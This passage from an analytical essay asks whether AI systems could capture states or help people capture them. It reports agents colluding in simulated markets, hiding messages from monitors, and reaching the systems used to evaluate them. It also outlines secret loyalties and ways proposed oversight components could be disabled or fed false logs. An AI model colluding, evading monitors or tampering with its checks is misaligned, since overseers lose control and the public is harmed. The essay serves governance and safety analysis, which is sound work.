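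There is some evidence that AI agents can collude without being told to. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) cites market simulations in which agents built on language models divided up products or competed less, although their instructions did not mention collusion. It also cites work on how agents can hide messages in ordinary-looking prices or product descriptions to coordinate without alerting a monitor. Keeping prices high in a simulated market is much easier than taking over a government, so these results show a tendency to collude but are little evidence of how far it extends. AI systems might, like the oligarchs, fight over most things but unite against the few that threatened them all, such as strict oversight. Copies of one model might agree more often, since they would tend to respond to a situation in the same way.

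In July 2026, OpenAI agents reached systems used to evaluate them, according to METR's investigation that August. The incident suggests that agents may interfere with a check on their own behaviour, but it is weak evidence about whether AI could capture a state. The agents had to get past computer security, whereas capturing a state requires controlling people with separate legal powers, some of whom will refuse to cooperate. Governments also remained free to respond, and California and the Federal Trade Commission took action against OpenAI.

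### Doing without collaborators

Every captor in the earlier cases needed helpers, and helpers can refuse or talk, as Mcebisi Jonas and Montesinos's bookkeeper did. A scheme is less likely to be exposed when fewer people know about it. In a hypothetical case where each person who knows has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing the scheme in a given year, the chance that nobody does is about 20 per cent if 1,600 people know and about 98 per cent if 16 do.

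People who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could do the work of these people, so a head of state or the head of an AI company might need very few human allies. They describe three dangers. Leaders could deploy AI systems that are openly loyal to them personally. Someone could train systems to have a secret loyalty, which would persist after an army or ministry adopted them. A small group could also have exclusive access to systems much better than anyone else's at planning, weapons design or hacking.

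A secret loyalty would work much like the power to appoint officials in every agency, except that nobody would know who had made the appointments. Copies of a model would also be less likely than human officials to disagree with one another. Among a thousand human officials, a few will probably refuse an illegal order, but a thousand copies of one model may all obey it or all refuse. A model that reliably refused such orders would therefore be a stronger safeguard than most armies, and one that obeyed them would be far more dangerous.

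This scenario also weakens the protection that comes from AI systems holding no office. A ruler who wants to escape the checks already has an office, a budget and the right to give orders, and lacks only enough willing subordinates. AI could fill that role without ambitions of its own. Warning institutions not to give power to AI does not help much if the person in charge wants to do it.

*Mythos and AI enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar point about hacking. It predicts that the offensive skills of Anthropic's Mythos model will spread to rival companies and eventually to openly available models. Fewer people would then be needed to disrupt a government at a critical moment. This complicates the hope that competing AI developers will restrain one another, because wider access to such systems gives more people the means to resist a captor but also creates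 more potential captors.

Relying on human collaborators also has drawbacks. Judges took Montesinos's money, and Guatemalan commanders would not defend an elected president. Replacing corruptible people with software could prevent some kinds of capture. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI officials, if successfully controlled, would not take bribes or build up their own power bases, which is one reason governments will want them. But these officials would also have no independent grounds for refusing the person who controls them, so control over their instructions would matter much more.

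Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers make models refuse to assist a coup, that auditors look for secret loyalties, and that several parties share access to the most capable systems. Shared access depends least on any one company being honest. The captures in Peru and South Africa became harder to sustain once several parties held evidence of them, and a coup may likewise be harder to carry out if several parties have the means to resist it. All three measures have to be in place before anyone attempts a coup, because a government that had already replaced its soldiers could ignore the auditors.

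### States that no longer need their citizens

A state might stop serving people even if nobody set out to capture it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments serve their citizens partly because they need them to pay taxes, fight in the army, staff government offices and mostly obey the law without constant force. Governments that wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers had reason to offer schools and political rights in return. On this account, investment in education and the rule of law helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies after two generations.

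AI could end this dependence. Labour has received around 60 per cent of American output for over a century, but if AI did most of the work, most of the income and tax revenue would come from AI. Automated police and soldiers could not side with a crowd. Elections might continue while AI systems drafted laws, advised politicians and carried out policies. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, which gets its income from oil or similar sources, needs little from its people and can use its wealth to keep the army and the elite loyal.

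The capture cases partly support this argument. A general strike removed Jorge Ubico in Guatemala in 1944, when no court there could have, and a strike works only where someone needs the strikers' labour. In South Africa and Peru, however, publicity and votes mattered more than strikes. Rentier states also vary more than the comparison suggests. Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and remains a democracy, probably because its institutions were strong before the oil arrived. Accountable government may therefore lose one of its supports when rulers stop depending on their people, but its collapse is not inevitable.

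Kulveit and colleagues' scenario has no captor, so it falls outside the usual definition of state capture. It would also be harder to resist in some respects, because there would be no one to prosecute and no secret for a whistleblower to reveal. Citizens who were no longer needed as workers would lose influence as taxpayers, strikers and potential soldiers at the same time. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

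Narayanan and Kapoor expect economic change to take decades, which would give institutions time to adapt. They also predict that people's work will increasingly consist of specifying and overseeing what AI does, so humans would remain necessary. If many of those people could refuse to carry out a decision, human oversight would preserve some of the dependence on people that Kulveit and colleagues fear losing. It would preserve much less if a few executives or officials did all the overseeing. Narayanan and Kapoor list the concentration of power and the erosion of democracy among the serious risks of AI.

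### Which captures get recorded

People mostly learn the details of a capture after it collapses, as they did in Tunisia and Peru, because captors who stay in power keep their files secret. Few people also write books about would-be captors who failed at the first attempt.

To see how this distorts the record, suppose that 100 people or firms try to capture a state. The checks stop 60 of them early, without much publicity, and the other 40 take over many checks. Of these, 25 eventually fall and leave good evidence, while 15 stay in control. Historians would then have 25 well-documented cases, all of captors who took over many checks and later fell, even though only 40 per cent of attempts got that far and only 62.5 per cent of those captors fell.

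The record therefore overstates how easily checks can be taken over and how likely captures are to end. These errors do not cancel out, because they concern different stages of a capture. Critics of the institutional argument rely on how many checks ordinary captors took over, and its defenders rely on known captures having ended, so both probably claim too much.

Surveys avoid part of the problem. The 1999 survey of firms found fairly low capture by business in half of the post-communist countries it covered, which is evidence that checks, or at least political competition, often work. But a few of the low scores reflected dominant rulers rather than strong checks. No survey or archive includes an agent more capable than all the institutions around it, and collecting more human cases would not provide one.

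Evidence about AI will have a similar bias, because investigators can study only the incidents that somebody detected. If more capable systems hide their actions better, a fall in the number of known incidents could mean either that the systems had become safer or that they had become harder to catch.

### Institutions built for AI agents

Some researchers want to design new institutions for AI instead of relying on those that developed to restrain people. The capture cases suggest asking who could take over the enforcers in each proposal, and how difficult that would be.

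Pierucci and colleagues propose a "governance graph", a public chart showing the standings an AI agent can have, such as active, warned, fined or suspended, and the conduct that moves it from one to another. A written manifest lists what is forbidden. Two components enforce it: the Oracle monitors logs of the agents' actions and messages, and the Controller imposes sanctions. Agents should comply, whatever their aims, if the sanction is larger than any gain from breaking the rules.

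That condition assumes that detection and punishment are certain. If the Oracle missed some violations, the sanction would have to be larger, as in Glaeser and Shleifer's model of courts. No sanction would deter an agent that could easily disable the Controller. An agent could also feed false logs to the Oracle or influence whoever writes the manifest. The operator who can replace all these components holds the equivalent of the appointing power and would be the most valuable target.

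The design does have some protection against capture. The graph stays fixed while the agents are running, and outsiders can inspect the rules and records without access to an agent's code. An auditor with an independent copy of the logs could publish a violation that the Controller had ignored, as South African journalists reported on cases that prosecutors had not pursued. Such an audit would not catch agents that hid their coordination in harmless-looking messages.

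Pierucci and colleagues observe that human institutions also rely on conscience, emotion and concern for reputation. They doubt that AI systems have dependable equivalents, so their scheme uses only formal sanctions. The cases suggest that this leaves out an important safeguard. Jonas and the Peruvian broadcaster Baruch Ivcher both said they had turned down fortunes when accepting looked more profitable and probably safer. If AI systems served as the Oracle and the Controller and responded only to incentives, somebody else would have to watch and reward them, and the problem of who checks that overseer would remain.

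*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes making AI agents answer to ordinary law through the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and each of its legally binding actions would carry a digital certificate linking the action to the company and its owners. An A-corp that harmed someone could lose money and computing power that its AI managers needed, which would give them a reason to be careful. Arbel and colleagues expect badly organised A-corps to run out of resources, leaving those that pursue consistent goals and guard their assets.

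The A-corps proposed by Arbel and colleagues would help a court work out whom to punish. They would also be rich, durable and single-minded organisations with the right to sue, and American railways once used similar advantages against the courts. The threat of damages works only while courts are willing and able to award them. The registry of A-corps would need protection too, because anyone who controlled it might shield a favoured company or shut out its rivals. Arbel and colleagues list an AI oligarchy among the objections to their plan. Human ownership may not prevent one, since a few owners could use their A-corps to capture the state.

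Chai (2026), in *Alignment as Institutional Design*, proposes placing the institutions inside the AI system. Chai compares today's training methods to a city that has police but no property rights, where supervisors must correct each wrong act. Chai would instead build the system from modules that compete for computing resources, arranged so that bad behaviour puts the module responsible at a disadvantage. For example, a module for rules would make unchecked exploration disadvantageous.

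Such modules would be less independent of each other than a court and a newspaper are, because they would share a designer and run inside the same system. Anyone able to change the design could weaken them all at once. Chai insists that humans must keep the power to set the structure, and claims only that misconduct can be discouraged, detected and corrected, not that the system will always behave well. Correcting it requires someone outside the system who can still change it when the system, its owner or the government opposes the change. That person would need protection from dismissal as much as a judge or auditor does.
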